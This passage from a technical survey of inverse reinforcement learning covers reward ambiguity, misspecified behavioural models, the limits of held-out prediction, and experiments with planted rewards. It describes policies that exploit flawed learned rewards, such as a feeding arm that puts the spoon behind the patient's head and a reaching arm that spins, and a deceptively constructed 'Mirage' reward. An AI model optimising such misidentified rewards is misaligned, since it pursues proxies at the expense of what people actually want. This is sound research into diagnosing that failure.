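is zero for the most common action in each state and negative for the rest. The optimal value of every state is then zero, $Q^*$ equals $r$, and the Boltzmann rule gives back $\pi$. If the analyst compares the two models on held-out data, or compares several discount factors, the result should be a tie. With a finite sample one of them may come out slightly ahead, but only because the fitting procedure favours different rewards in the two cases.

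### The same reward after a landslide

If the demonstrator is soft-optimal, the log-policy reward differs from the true reward only by potential shaping. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that in that case it gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, provided that the transition rule and discount factor stay the same.

Suppose the soft-optimal cyclist earns 1 for each step she stays in the valley, with $\gamma=0.9$ and an entropy bonus with coefficient 1. If she starts in the valley, staying there forever is worth 10 under her true reward, and climbing the hill and never returning is worth 0. Under the log-policy reward, the two values are −1.7 and −11.7, so the difference is still 10.

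Now a landslide blocks the road down, and every attempt to descend leaves her on the hilltop. The table compares what she would do with what an analyst would predict from the log-policy reward.

| Step | Before the landslide | Log-policy reward | After the landslide | Predicted from the log-policy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the valley | 84% | −0.17 | 98% | 84% |
| Climb | 16% | −1.86 | 2% | 16% |
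| Stay on the hilltop | 33% | −1.09 | 50% | 33% |
| Try to descend | 67% | −0.41 | 50% | 67% |

The cyclist almost stops climbing because she could no longer get back, but the prediction doesn't change, because the reward only records her earlier behaviour. In the proof, the value $V=0$ solves the equations under every transition rule, so a soft-optimal planner with this reward returns the old policy in any environment with the same states and actions.

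Every state has the same value under this reward, so all of the cyclist's foresight is represented as a taste for particular actions. Cao and colleagues note that many inverse reinforcement learning methods start from a formula that implicitly assumes equal state values, and so treat the demonstrator as short-sighted. They also connect the problem to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people's decision rules change when their circumstances change. A pattern fitted to old decisions may therefore fail when a government uses it to plan a new policy.

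*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives an example in which an optimal agent leaves its starting point for one of two places and collects its reward on the way back from one of them. Moving the reward from the return trip to the outward action leaves the optimal policy unchanged. But if the two outward actions swap destinations, an agent with the moved reward keeps taking the old action and ends up in the wrong place.

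Auditors of language models face a version of this problem when they try to infer what objective a model has learned. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) points out that two reward functions may produce identical outputs in training but very different behaviour once the inputs change. It suggests reporting a distribution over plausible rewards instead of a single one.

### When the reward depends only on the state

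The log-policy reward depends on the action. An analyst could rule it out by allowing only rewards that depend on the state, and then a fit can fail. Cao and colleagues give the exact condition. Fix one action $a_0$. A state-only reward can explain the policy if and only if some set of state values $v$ satisfies

$$\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(a_0\mid s)}=\gamma\sum_{s'}\big[P(s'\mid s,a)-P(s'\mid s,a_0)\big]\,v(s')$$

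for every state and action. With 100 states and 4 actions, this is 300 equations in 100 unknowns, so most policies fail.

The cyclist's policy from before the landslide fails for the same reason that AIRL couldn't fit it: her choices in the valley and on the hilltop imply different gaps between the two states' values, 1.87 and 0.76. The analyst now knows that at least one of her assumptions is wrong, but not which. Here the reward class is at fault, because the cyclist's reward depends on what she does. But suppose a second cyclist cares only about where she is, and weighs differences in value about 2.5 times as heavily in the valley, where she is fresh, as on the hilltop, where she is tired. She makes each choice as often as the first cyclist, but the fault is now in the behavioural model. If the analyst responds to the poor fit by letting the reward depend on actions, she will fit both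 cyclists perfectly, but for the second this hides the mistake in the behavioural model instead of correcting it.

A good fit doesn't clear the behavioural model either. Suppose the equations have a solution $v$ at the true discount factor $\gamma$, and the analyst assumes $\gamma'$ instead. Then $(\gamma/\gamma')\,v$ solves her version of the equations. A wrong discount factor therefore never worsens the fit of an unrestricted state-only reward, but the reward she infers for each state becomes

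$$r'(s)=r(s)+\Big(\frac{\gamma}{\gamma'}-1\Big)v(s).$$

If an analyst assumes a discount factor of 0.5 when the true one is 0.9, she adds 0.8 times the state's long-run value to its reward. A cyclist who earns 1 for every step that begins in the valley appears to earn 1.8. On a larger map, a dull junction on the way to a popular café would appear attractive in itself, because an analyst who underestimates people's patience needs another reason why they keep going to the junction.

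### Hidden information, misread actions and long-term plans

In practice, analysts use restricted reward classes and finite data, and a false account of the demonstrator usually makes their predictions somewhat less accurate. In an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans argue that this loss of accuracy can be too small to notice. They describe three things an analyst might get wrong: what the demonstrator knows, what she can do, and what she is planning.

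Their example of hidden information is a person who walks to a café that has already closed. If the analyst assumes that the person knew it was closed, she will infer that he wanted a walk. Someone who takes a drug that doesn't work may believe that it does, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects. All three explanations fit the observed behaviour, and each implies a different preference.

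An analyst who is wrong about what a person can do may think the person rejected an option they never had, as with the cyclist and the river path. When the record is a video, the analyst must also decide what counts as an action. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a pilot who hits back by reflex when attacked. Whether the blow reveals anything about his values depends on mental processes that video doesn't record, so labelling it as an action like any other means assuming that it does.

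Long-term plans are the hardest case for held-out prediction. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A model that includes the goal could be right on all 100, but small errors elsewhere in it could easily make it wrong on more than one day. A system that chose between the models by accuracy might then choose the first and find her additional boring tasks.

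The log score, or log-likelihood, penalises the first model more heavily for day 100 than accuracy does, but that model can still score better than the one with the goal. If the first model gives the boring task a probability of 0.99 every day, its total log loss over the 100 days is 5.6. The model with the goal does better only if it gives the right action a probability of at least 94.6 per cent on a typical day. It can have the right goal and still score worse because its predictions for her days off are a little too uncertain.

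Steinhardt and Evans discuss the same objection and accept that a correct account of someone's goals might allow finer predictions. But they note that linguists expected models with grammatical trees to outperform models that used only the preceding words, and the simpler models got better log scores. The truer account therefore doesn't always predict better, though this example can't show how often that happens with preferences. Steinhardt and Evans suggest concentrating on the few predictions most closely tied to the reward, such as the one for day 100, but this requires the analyst to know in advance which predictions those are.

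They also simulated a procrastinator. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and does it on the last. A rational person would do it on the first day or never. The researchers fixed the disutility of the work at 1 and used a program to infer how much Alice values finishing. After six days of waiting, a model of Alice as rational apart from random noise gave a very high probability that finishing was worth less to her than the disutility of the work. That model's low estimate agrees with her behaviour on eight of the nine days. When she finally did the work, the model attributed the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate ended not much above where it started. A second model allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give extra weight to the immediate present, and never gave a high probability that she didn't care.

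Such mistakes can be harder to catch when the data are short snapshots of many people, which companies often hold instead of long records of a few. If a politician's support rises by 2 points between two polls of different people, 2 per cent of voters may have switched to her, or 6 per cent may have switched to her and 4 per cent away. Similarly, it is hard to tell from snapshots whether people behave differently because they have different plans or because they are at different stages of the same plan. Even a long record of one person's time online may include every evening she spent reading course notes but omit the exam she was preparing for.

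### High test accuracy and useless policies

The best-known experiments on this problem used comparisons instead of demonstrations. In preference-based reward learning, a person sees two trajectories and says which is better, and a program fits a reward that makes the preferred trajectories score higher. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied three simulated robot arms: one had to reach a target, one had to feed a patient with a spoon, and one had to scratch an itch.

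The researchers chose a true reward for each task and used it to label 52,326 pairs of trajectories. They generated the trajectories by adding different amounts of noise to a competent policy. They fitted a neural network to the labels and tested it on held-out pairs. Then they trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one, each for a million steps of reinforcement learning, and averaged the results over three runs.

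| Task | Test pairs ranked correctly | Success, trained on the learned reward | Success, trained on the true reward | Learned-reward score of the first policy | Learned-reward score of the second policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

The last two columns rule out a failure of reinforcement learning. In every task the worse policy scored higher under the learned reward, so training had optimised that reward. Overfitting doesn't explain the result either, because accuracy was similar on the test and training pairs.

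In most of the recorded attempts at the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the signed distance between spoon and mouth ranked them about as well as the absolute distance did. The network learned the signed distance, which gives a spoon behind the patient's head a higher reward than one in his mouth. Almost no test pair included a spoon behind the head. The reaching arm folded up and spun very fast, although the same network had correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach.

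Irrelevant inputs made the problem worse. On the reaching task, performance fell almost in proportion to the number of inputs, such as joint angles, that had no effect on the true reward. Removing these inputs also improved test accuracy slightly, so the problem was partly detectable from the data. But across the experiments, Tien and colleagues found no strong relation between validation error and performance. Some networks with more than 99 per cent test accuracy produced bad policies, and sometimes a more accurate network produced a worse policy than a less accurate one.

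Unlike the log-policy construction, this failure involved no false model of a person, because the labels came from the true reward. The test pairs came from the same limited set of behaviour as the training pairs, and the trained policy went outside that set. An analyst who infers rewards from demonstrations faces both problems.

### Low average error and high regret

A learned reward can have low test error and still lead to high regret. Suppose an analyst learns a reward from comparisons between rides, and it is right about every road except a gravel track, which it values at +5 when the track is worth −5 to cyclists. If one recorded ride in 1,000 uses the track, the average error per ride is 0.01, and the reward ranks at least 99.8 per cent of random pairs correctly. But a planner using this reward sends every cyclist over the gravel wherever it can. If the best alternative is worth 0,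 each cyclist loses 5.

The planner has made the gravel ride a thousand times as common as it was in the test. The coverage constant $K$ in Gleave and colleagues' bound on regret accounts for this increase. Test error is a poor guide to regret unless the analyst also limits how far the new policy can move from the tested behaviour.

Language models offer a way to check this, because engineers use the same learned rewards with both weak and strong optimisation. In best-of-$N$ sampling, a model writes $N$ answers and the program keeps the one with the highest learned reward. This makes no answer more than $N$ times as common as it would be without selection, so at $N=16$ the learned reward's average error on the kept answers is at most 16 times its average error on unselected answers. Reinforcement learning has no such limit unless an engineer adds one. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared 113 reward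 models and found that accuracy on its test set strongly predicted their performance in best-of-$N$ sampling. Performance in reinforcement learning also depended on whether the reward model and the policy came from the same family of models.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) studied reinforcement learning directly. A reward model's accuracy on the RewardBench 2 test set correlated negatively with how much it improved a language model. Accuracy on prompts similar to those used in training was a better guide. The "true" reward in these experiments was itself a learned model, but the pattern was similar when the researchers used another language model as the judge. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the difference between test accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy the "proxy gap". It reports that accuracy on its own test set, which covers individual users' preferences,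 tracks policy quality much more closely than accuracy on other test sets does.

Higher predictive accuracy often does lead to better policies. *ResponseRank* (2025) tested a new way of learning rewards from comparisons on three simulated walking and swimming robots and a motorway-merging task, with 5,000 comparisons and five runs for each configuration. The new method's rewards were generally more accurate than the standard method's, and the policies trained on them were generally better too. Tien and colleagues, by contrast, had deliberately picked tasks on which higher accuracy didn't help.

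Robot tasks that depend on fine detail remain difficult for reward models. *Position* (2026), which argues that reward models for robots need examples of bad behaviour, compared three such models with people's rankings of recorded attempts. Agreement fell to about 60 to 65 per cent for pouring and for turning an object round, and to between 52 and 62 per cent for using tools. Guessing would give 50 per cent. All three models nevertheless predicted high rewards. The ranking test exposed the problem here because it included the kinds of attempt that the models couldn't tell apart.

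### What held-out prediction is good for

Testing predictions on held-out data is still the easiest way to catch several faults. A network that has memorised its training trips will assign noticeably lower likelihood to new ones. If the reward class or the planner is badly wrong, the model may fail to predict even common choices, as the five-step planner did with the cyclist who rode to the distant lake.

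The analyst needs a baseline to interpret the score, because the loss includes the demonstrator's own randomness. A loss of 0.6 per choice could be perfect for an erratic cyclist and terrible for a predictable one. A classifier that predicts actions directly, without inferring a reward, roughly indicates the lowest achievable loss. If the reward-based model does clearly worse, at least one of its assumptions or computations is at fault. If it does equally well, it has probably matched the demonstrator's policy, but this comparison can't establish that the inferred reward is correct.

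Sometimes a matched policy is all she needs. If the average loss is within 0.005 of the minimum, the predicted probability of any action is off by at most 5 percentage points on average over the states the demonstrator visits. That is accurate enough to forecast traffic on an unchanged road network, and the forecast doesn't depend on whether drivers dislike tolls or dislike where the toll roads go. If she also has independent reason to believe drivers are soft-optimal, van der Laan and colleagues' theorem lets her compare other policies on the same network.

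Predicting choices in a second environment is a harder test, since the log-policy reward would generally fail it. Steinhardt and Evans point out that a reward inferred to guide a machine will normally be used in a new environment. A software agent would never do most of what people do in videos and books, so even a perfect prediction of the next human action does not determine what the agent should do instead.

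## Experiments with a planted reward

In a simulation, an analyst can choose the reward to be inferred, whereas she has no way to look up the reward of a real cyclist. She plants a reward, such as −1 for every 100 metres of climbing, computes how a demonstrator with that reward would ride, and records some of the rides. She gives the inference program the recorded rides but not the reward, then compares its answer with the reward she planted.

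She should score the returned reward separately from the policy that the program fitted along the way. Sanghvi and colleagues scored both when they compared exact and approximate planners. In Obstacleworld, for example, they planted a reward of 0.2 for a path, 0 for an obstacle and 1 for the goal. They scored the returned reward by its EPIC distance from the planted one, and by how much value an agent would lose by following the best policy for the returned reward. They scored the fitted policy by how well it predicted the demonstrator's path and how much value it lost.

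A large distance shows that something went wrong, but not what. To find the cause, the experimenter has to change the program one part at a time.

### Replacing one part at a time

This method has a precedent in ordinary reinforcement learning. In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019) studied Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the value of each action from the rewards it receives. They wrote three versions of the algorithm: one that knows the transition rule and updates every state and action exactly, one that works from samples, and one that also reuses stored experience. They ran these on eight problems small enough to compute the true values, so they could study the effect of a limited network without sampling error and then add sampling back.

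To separate the network's limits from those of the training procedure, they also found the function closest to the true values that the network could represent, and compared its error with that of the function exact training produced. With small networks, exact training often had a much larger error than this best possible function, so a small network made training harder as well as limiting what could be represented. Large networks did better overall despite overfitting. Training diverged in only 0.9 per cent of the experiments, and shifts in the training data, a popular explanation for instability, had little relation to performance.

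Nobody seems to have published the same protocol for inverse reinforcement learning, but it is easy to adapt. The experimenter can replace four parts.

| Part | In the program under test | Ideal replacement | Error it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | A finite record | Exact frequencies of every state and action | Statistical |
| Planner | A trained policy or a shallow search | An exact solution | Approximation, from planning |
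| Reward class | A few features | A class that contains the planted reward | Approximation, from the class |
| Behavioural model | The analyst's assumption | The rule that generated the demonstrations | Misspecification |

To get the exact frequencies, she solves one linear equation per state for $d(s)$, the discounted share of time that the demonstrator spends there:

$$d(s')=(1-\gamma)\,p_0(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}d(s)\,\pi^E(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a),$$

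where $p_0$ is the distribution of starting states. The discounted version of the expected prediction loss is then

$$L(r)=-\sum_s d(s)\sum_a\pi^E(a\mid s)\log\pi_r(a\mid s),$$

and she can fit the reward to this instead of to a sample.

The last two replacements are not independent because, as the voucher example showed, a class that contains the planted reward is guaranteed to remove approximation error only if the behavioural model is correct.

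The same example shows why the experimenter should introduce faults into an ideal program as well as repair them in a faulty one. The voucher analyst's search, sample, reward class and delay factor all had faults, and her program returned 0.5 instead of 2. The middle column of the table shows the result of repairing one part of her program, and the right-hand column shows the result of introducing a fault into one part of an ideal program.

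| Part | Error after repairing only this part | Error after spoiling only this part |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Sample | 1.50 | 0.81 |
| Reward class | 1.50 | 0 |
| Delay factor | 1.50 | 0.89 |

Repairing the sample, the class or the delay factor makes no difference while the search still stops at 0.5. An experimenter who tried only repairs would conclude that all three were harmless, although two of them can cause errors of more than 0.8 on their own. It makes sense to check the search first.

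### A likelihood test for the search

The sample optimum $r_N$ has the lowest loss on the recorded data of any reward in the class. If the class contains the planted reward $r^*$, then $L_N(r_N)\le L_N(r^*)$. So if the experimenter finds that

$$L_N(r^*)<L_N(\tilde r_N),$$

the search has missed a better reward that it could have returned, and the optimiser has failed. The test needs no new fit, only the loss of two known rewards.

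On the 100 voucher choices, under the analyst's model, the planted value of 2 has a loss of 0.691 and the returned value of 0.5 has a loss of 0.786. The search has failed, because the value it returned fits worse than the planted one. If she lets the search finish, it returns 1.5, with a loss of 0.673. This is still wrong by 0.5, but it fits better than the planted value, so even a perfect search would not have returned 2. The remaining error must have another cause, in this case the sample and the delay factor. If the returned and planted values have equal losses, the cause may be ambiguity.

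A search can pass this test without having finished. Suppose the analyst replaces the sample with the exact fifty-fifty split but keeps the wrong delay factor. The planted value has a loss of 0.771, and the unfinished search's answer of 0.5 passes with a loss of 0.731, even though a complete search would have reached 0.694. The planted reward fits so badly under the wrong model that almost any other value has a lower loss. With the correct delay factor, the losses are 0.693 for the planted value and 0.762 for the returned one, so the test detects the failure. The experimenter should therefore run the test with the correct behavioural model first.

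The test result also depends on the planner used to compute the losses. At the quiet junction where 20 per cent of drivers pay a toll, the half-trained policy led the program to infer a weight of −2.77 instead of the planted −1.39. If the experimenter computes the losses for both weights with that same policy, −2.77 fits better and the program passes, but with an exact planner −1.39 fits better and the program fails.

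A useful follow-up is to start a search at the planted reward. If that search stays there, while searches from other starting points end at rewards that fit worse, the other searches have probably stopped at local peaks.

### Dividing the error between two faults

Once the search works, the experimenter may want to know how much of the remaining error comes from a poor reward class and how much from a wrong behavioural model. She runs the program with each of the four combinations of a good or poor reward class and a right or wrong behavioural model, and measures the distance between the planted and returned rewards. The numbers here are invented.

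| Reward class | Correct model | Wrong model |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the planted reward | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Poor | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The poor class adds 0.15 to the distance with the correct model and 0.35 with the wrong one. The wrong model adds 0.40 with the poor class and 0.20 without it. Introducing the poor class first therefore attributes 0.15 to the class and 0.40 to the model, while introducing the wrong model first attributes 0.35 to the class and 0.20 to the model.

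Averaging over the two orders gives 0.25 to the class and 0.30 to the model. These add up to 0.55, the whole increase from 0.05 to 0.60. The first 0.05 comes from elsewhere, such as the finite sample. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value and use it to divide a joint profit among partners. For $k$ faults, the share of fault $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{k!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\big[D(\text{faults up to and including }i)-D(\text{faults before }i)\big],$$

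where $D$ is the distance with the listed faults present. Four faults can occur in 24 orders, but she needs only 16 combinations to compute all of them.

The average is a convention that hides the interaction between the faults. Separately, the two faults add 0.15 and 0.20, but together they add 0.55, so 0.20 of the error appears only when both are present. The average splits this amount equally. An engineer who can make only one repair should use the table instead. Starting from 0.60, a better class would reduce the distance by 0.35 and a better model by 0.40. A share can also be negative, since a wrong delay factor can offset an unlucky sample.

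Random variation between runs limits how precisely she can measure each share of the error. If the distance has a standard deviation of 0.10 and she runs each combination ten times, the difference of 0.05 between the shares of 0.25 and 0.30 has a standard error of about 0.045. She would need about 32 runs of each combination to reduce the standard error to 0.025, half the difference.

### Tasks with a single fault

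An experimenter can design environments in which only one thing is likely to go wrong, instead of repairing the program. In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) built a set of such tasks. Each task was meant to test one thing and be as simple as possible, and the set was meant to cover a wide range of abilities. They ran each algorithm 15 times per task, for 500,000 steps, and scored the final policy from 0 for random behaviour to 1 for optimal behaviour. An optimal demonstrator supplied as many demonstration steps as each algorithm had for training, which leaves little room for statistical error in tasks this small.

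| Task | Planted reward | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| RiskyPath | 1 at the goal, −100 in a trap | Allowing for chance |
| EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm− | 1 everywhere, or −1 everywhere | Bias towards long or short episodes |
| LargestSum | 1 for picking the half of a list with the larger sum | Handling 50 inputs |
| InitShift | 2, 1 or −1 at the ends of a branching path | Starting somewhere new |
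| NoisyObs | 1 at the centre of a grid | Ignoring 20 irrelevant inputs |
| Branching | 1 after ten correct choices in a row | Exploration |

RiskyPath comes closest to a test that changes only the behavioural model. A safe route reaches the goal in two steps, while a shortcut reaches it in one but leads to the trap half the time. The original maximum entropy method, from 2008, assumes that the demonstrator follows each trajectory with a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward, as if she could control chance outcomes. A lucky shortcut earns the most, so this model wrongly treats the shortcut as attractive to someone with the planted reward, and the method scored badly. Maximum causal entropy, which accounts for chance, scored well with the same kind of demonstrations. Its model was not exactly right either, because the demonstrator was optimal rather than soft-optimal,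 but the mismatch did little harm here.

In the two EarlyTerm tasks, the agent can move between two states for ten steps or end the episode early. Freire and colleagues tested three implementations of GAIL. Two matched the demonstrator when every reward was 1 and did worse than random when every reward was −1. The third did the opposite. Testing on either task alone would have missed the bias in at least one implementation.

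LargestSum turned out to test the reward class as well, because its planted reward depends on the action. The versions of AIRL and preference learning that allowed the reward to depend only on the state did poorly because of approximation error. But most of the other algorithms also fell short of the demonstrator, so the many inputs caused difficulty too.

InitShift tests for ambiguity. The demonstrator starts at the root of a tree and goes to the end worth 2. The learner starts on the other branch, where it must choose between ends worth 1 and −1. No demonstration ever reaches either of these ends, so more demonstrations would not have helped. Every method that relied on demonstrations failed. Those with action-dependent rewards did worse than random, because they tended to reward the second of two actions, which the demonstrator had always taken, while the learner needed the first. Preference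 learning solved the task easily, because it used comparisons between trajectories that the learner itself had tried.

Tasks like these also help engineers judge a fix. Freire and colleagues added an exploration bonus to a preference-learning program, and its score rose on Branching but was poor on two tasks with large state spaces. They suggest the bonus made the program explore too much in those two tasks. In a single complicated environment, the two effects might have cancelled out.

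The main weakness of these experiments, for our purposes, is that they score policies rather than the inferred rewards. A low score can come from a bad reward, poor reinforcement learning or bad settings, and Freire and colleagues mostly kept the default settings. They did train an agent on the planted reward as a control, and most of its runs came close to the optimum. A high score is even weaker evidence about the reward, since behavioural cloning often scored near 1 without inferring a reward.

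### Learned rewards in a maze

Gleave and colleagues measured the rewards directly in PointMaze, where a simulated particle must get round a wall to reach a goal. They planted a reward and tried four methods of learning it. One fitted a network to the planted reward's values, one learned from comparisons between short trajectories, and two were versions of AIRL, which received 100,000 steps of demonstrations. They then trained new policies on each learned reward, in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. The table gives the planted reward that these policies collected, averaged over nine runs, where higher is better.

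| Reward | EPIC distance from the planted reward | Policy trained alongside the reward | New policy, same maze | New policy, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 0.000 | – | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression on reward values | 0.026 | – | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preference comparisons | 0.057 | – | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.404 | −5.4 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.894 | −5.1 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

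The policies AIRL trained while inferring the reward did about as well as policies trained on the planted reward, but new policies trained on its final rewards did terribly. Poor reinforcement learning is an unlikely explanation, because the same training procedure worked well with the planted reward, as the control in the first row shows. The failure was not due to an unlucky run either, because Gleave and colleagues had kept the best of five AIRL runs.

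The action-dependent version's EPIC distance of 0.894 corresponds to a correlation of about −0.6 between the canonical rewards, so its reward was worse than one unrelated to the planted reward. The state-only version did better, with a correlation of about 0.67, but neither version did well. The two versions used the same method and planted reward but different reward classes, and the difference in their results fits the theory that AIRL needs a state-only reward to separate the reward from shaping.

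The experiment can't show why AIRL failed. The regression and preference methods received labels computed from the planted reward, so they didn't have to infer anything from a demonstrator's choices. AIRL assumes a soft-optimal demonstrator, but the trained agent it learned from may not have been soft-optimal, and AIRL's own training may not have converged. To separate these causes, an experimenter could give AIRL an exactly soft-optimal demonstrator and compare AIRL's discriminator with the demonstrator's known action probabilities.

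Even when the planted reward is known, the measured distance from it depends on which transitions the experimenter compares. Gleave and colleagues designed a deceptive reward called Mirage, which equals the planted reward except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Policies trained on Mirage scored about −30. Yet Mirage's EPIC distance was only 0.017 on transitions from a random policy, smaller than that of any learned reward, and 0.00005 on transitions from an expert. The distance rose to 0.397 only when they mixed the two policies, so that the particle got round the wall and then wandered.

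### Retraining from scratch

The maze results suggest a simple test, in which we freeze the learned reward, train a new policy on it from a random start, and score that policy with the planted reward. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied this test for rewards learned from preference comparisons. They generated the preferences from the planted reward using exactly the choice model that the learner assumed, so the behavioural model was not misspecified.

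In McKinney and colleagues' first experiment, a simulated HalfCheetah robot learned to run. They trained a policy while learning the reward, and this policy supplied the trajectories for comparison. They increased its training from 1 million steps to 8 million but kept the number of comparisons at 2,000. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each. With more training, the original policies performed better, but the new policies trained on the learned rewards performed worse.

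They suggest that a well-trained policy produces mostly good trajectories, so the reward network gets few examples of bad behaviour turning into good behaviour. A new policy starts out behaving badly and needs guidance on how to make that change. If they are right, optimising the original policy better left the reward network short of useful data, and an experimenter who scored only that policy would have recommended more optimisation.

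Their second experiment used a 20 by 20 grid, with a wall separating an inside room, where the agent should stay, from an outside room. They computed the new policies exactly instead of training them, as in the replacement protocol, so bad results had to come from the reward. With a single reward network, some new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. When they averaged five networks, every new policy did at least as well as its original, while the originals hardly changed.

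The original policies mostly stayed inside, so the program had little data about the outside room, and single networks sometimes wrongly gave cells there very high rewards. Averaging the networks made these errors smaller. Missing data, and the network's arbitrary outputs where data were missing, explain the failure better than misspecification or the reward class, because the choice model was correct and the network received a separate input for every cell.

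A third experiment, on an empty 10-by-10 grid, didn't reproduce the HalfCheetah result. More training of the original policy caused no clear harm to the new policies. However, the inferred reward's EPIC distance from the planted reward began to rise after 400,000 steps, so the inferred reward was getting worse even though the policies' scores didn't show it. The retraining test can therefore miss errors that a direct comparison of rewards detects.

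### Language models with known rewards

More recent work has applied the idea to language models. Engineers often train these models by reinforcement learning on a reward model's scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. An experimenter who knows which reward model the engineers used can use it as the planted reward. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct several known reward models using only responses written before and after training.

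If training reaches its exact optimum, the probability of a response $\tau$ to a prompt $x$ becomes

$$\pi_E(\tau\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(\tau\mid x)\,\exp\{R(x,\tau)/\beta\}}{Z(x)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model, $R$ is the reward, $\beta$ is the weight on the penalty and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. A response that became much more common must therefore have had a high reward. To avoid computing $Z(x)$, Beigi and colleagues gave a network one response from the trained model and several from the original, and fitted its scores so that the trained model's response got the highest. This can determine the reward only up to a constant for each prompt.

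The reconstructed rewards had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the planted ones. That is far better than either version of AIRL managed in the maze, but a correlation of 0.89 still leaves about a fifth of the variance unexplained. If the two sets of scores jointly followed a bell curve, they would rank about 15 per cent of random pairs in opposite orders. Beigi and colleagues also trained new models on the reconstructed rewards, and these won against the originally trained ones about half the time, within 2 per cent. This retraining test is stronger than scoring a policy that learned alongside the reward. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that the reward remains ambiguous and don't claim to recover the exact one used in training.

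The formula for $\pi_E$ is also the optimal solution to the model's training problem, so the behavioural model was correct by construction except for the error left by training that stopped short of the optimum. The result is good evidence that the fitting procedure works on large models, but it provides no evidence about how the procedure performs when the demonstrator's decision rule is unknown.

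In another recent test, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* simulated a demonstrator with 20 actions and gave its method a second, independent sample of states and the outcomes people obtained in them. This sample supplied the average reward in each state, which an analyst would otherwise fix by convention. The recovered rewards were more accurate than those from methods that used only the behaviour.

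### From simulated demonstrators to real people

Most planted-reward experiments generate demonstrations with the rule the learner assumes, or one close to it, so misspecification error is zero or small by construction. Experimenters can also plant a bias, as Hong, Bhatia and Dragan did with false beliefs and short-sightedness, but only one they have thought of and can write down. Rawat and Rust observe that real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes suboptimal, and that the recorded features inevitably omit things the expert cared about. Results from simulated demonstrators may not carry over to human ones. In Orsini and colleagues' study of adversarial imitation, for example, the best reward formula differed between simulated and human demonstrations.

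A compromise is to plant the reward in real people by giving them a goal, as Hong and colleagues did with the landing pad in their spacecraft game. People may still care about other things, such as finishing quickly. But their mistakes are real, so the experimenter doesn't have to invent a theory of them.

The replacement protocol also works best in the least realistic environments, because exact planners and exact frequencies require an environment small enough to solve. McKinney and colleagues' empty grid shows that a failure in a larger problem can disappear in a small one. To address this limitation, Fu and colleagues checked whether the trends from their small problems persisted on simulated robots, and found that large networks again did best and divergence was again rare. An experimenter can do the same with rewards, for example by testing whether a richer reward class or more demonstrations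 help as much on a large map as on a small one. On the large map, though, she cannot calculate exactly how much each part contributes to the error.

Finally, the result for one planted reward may not hold for another. Suppose a cyclist chooses between a lane and a muddy track, and the analyst records 100 rides and uses the correct model. If the planted reward for the track is −1 relative to the lane, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.23. If it is −5, the usual formula gives a standard error of 1.2, and in 51 per cent of samples the cyclist never takes the track, so no finite estimate exists. Only the planted reward differs between the two cases, but an experimenter who planted −1 would conclude that 100 rides were enough.

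She should therefore draw many planted rewards and report the average error, the spread and the worst case. The results will depend on the distribution she draws from. If none of the rewards includes scenery, she cannot learn from the results how the program would perform with cyclists who ride for the view.

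## What can be separated when the true reward is unknown

An analyst who studies real cyclists has no planted reward to compare her answer with. More data and computing can bring her closer to the best reward in her class, but she never observes the true reward, where the chain of errors starts. The table shows how much she can learn about each component of the error.

| Component | What demonstrations alone can show | Extra data that would help | What she must assume |
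|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | Whether longer searches and new starting points change the answer | None, only more computing | That no better reward lies where the search never went, unless the likelihood is concave |
| Statistical | An interval around the best reward in the class | More demonstrations, especially of rare actions | That the new demonstrators resemble the old ones |
| Approximation | How far the fitted reward moves when the class grows or the planner looks further ahead | Records of features she left out | Which features could matter |
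| Misspecification | That some assumption is false, if the fit is poor | The same people in other environments, their beliefs, or tasks with known rewards | How people turn wants into actions |

Approximation error is the gap between two rewards that the analyst's own model defines, so she can measure its size, but she can't tell how much of her total error it causes. In the voucher shop, with plenty of data, she could buy software that stores any value of $x$ and see her estimate move from 1.00 to 1.11. But she couldn't tell from the customer's choices whether that change brought her closer to the real valuation. She also couldn't learn from them that the coarse software would have done no harm if she had used the right delay factor.

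The cause of a poor fit is just as hard to identify. A state-only reward fitted the two cyclists in the valley and on the hilltop equally badly, although the cause was the reward class for one and the behavioural model for the other. Prediction loss can't separate these causes, because if rewards may depend on the action, the log-policy reward fits any policy. The misspecification term is then zero, and the whole shortfall counts as approximation error, whatever its cause.

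### The argument that behaviour can't settle it

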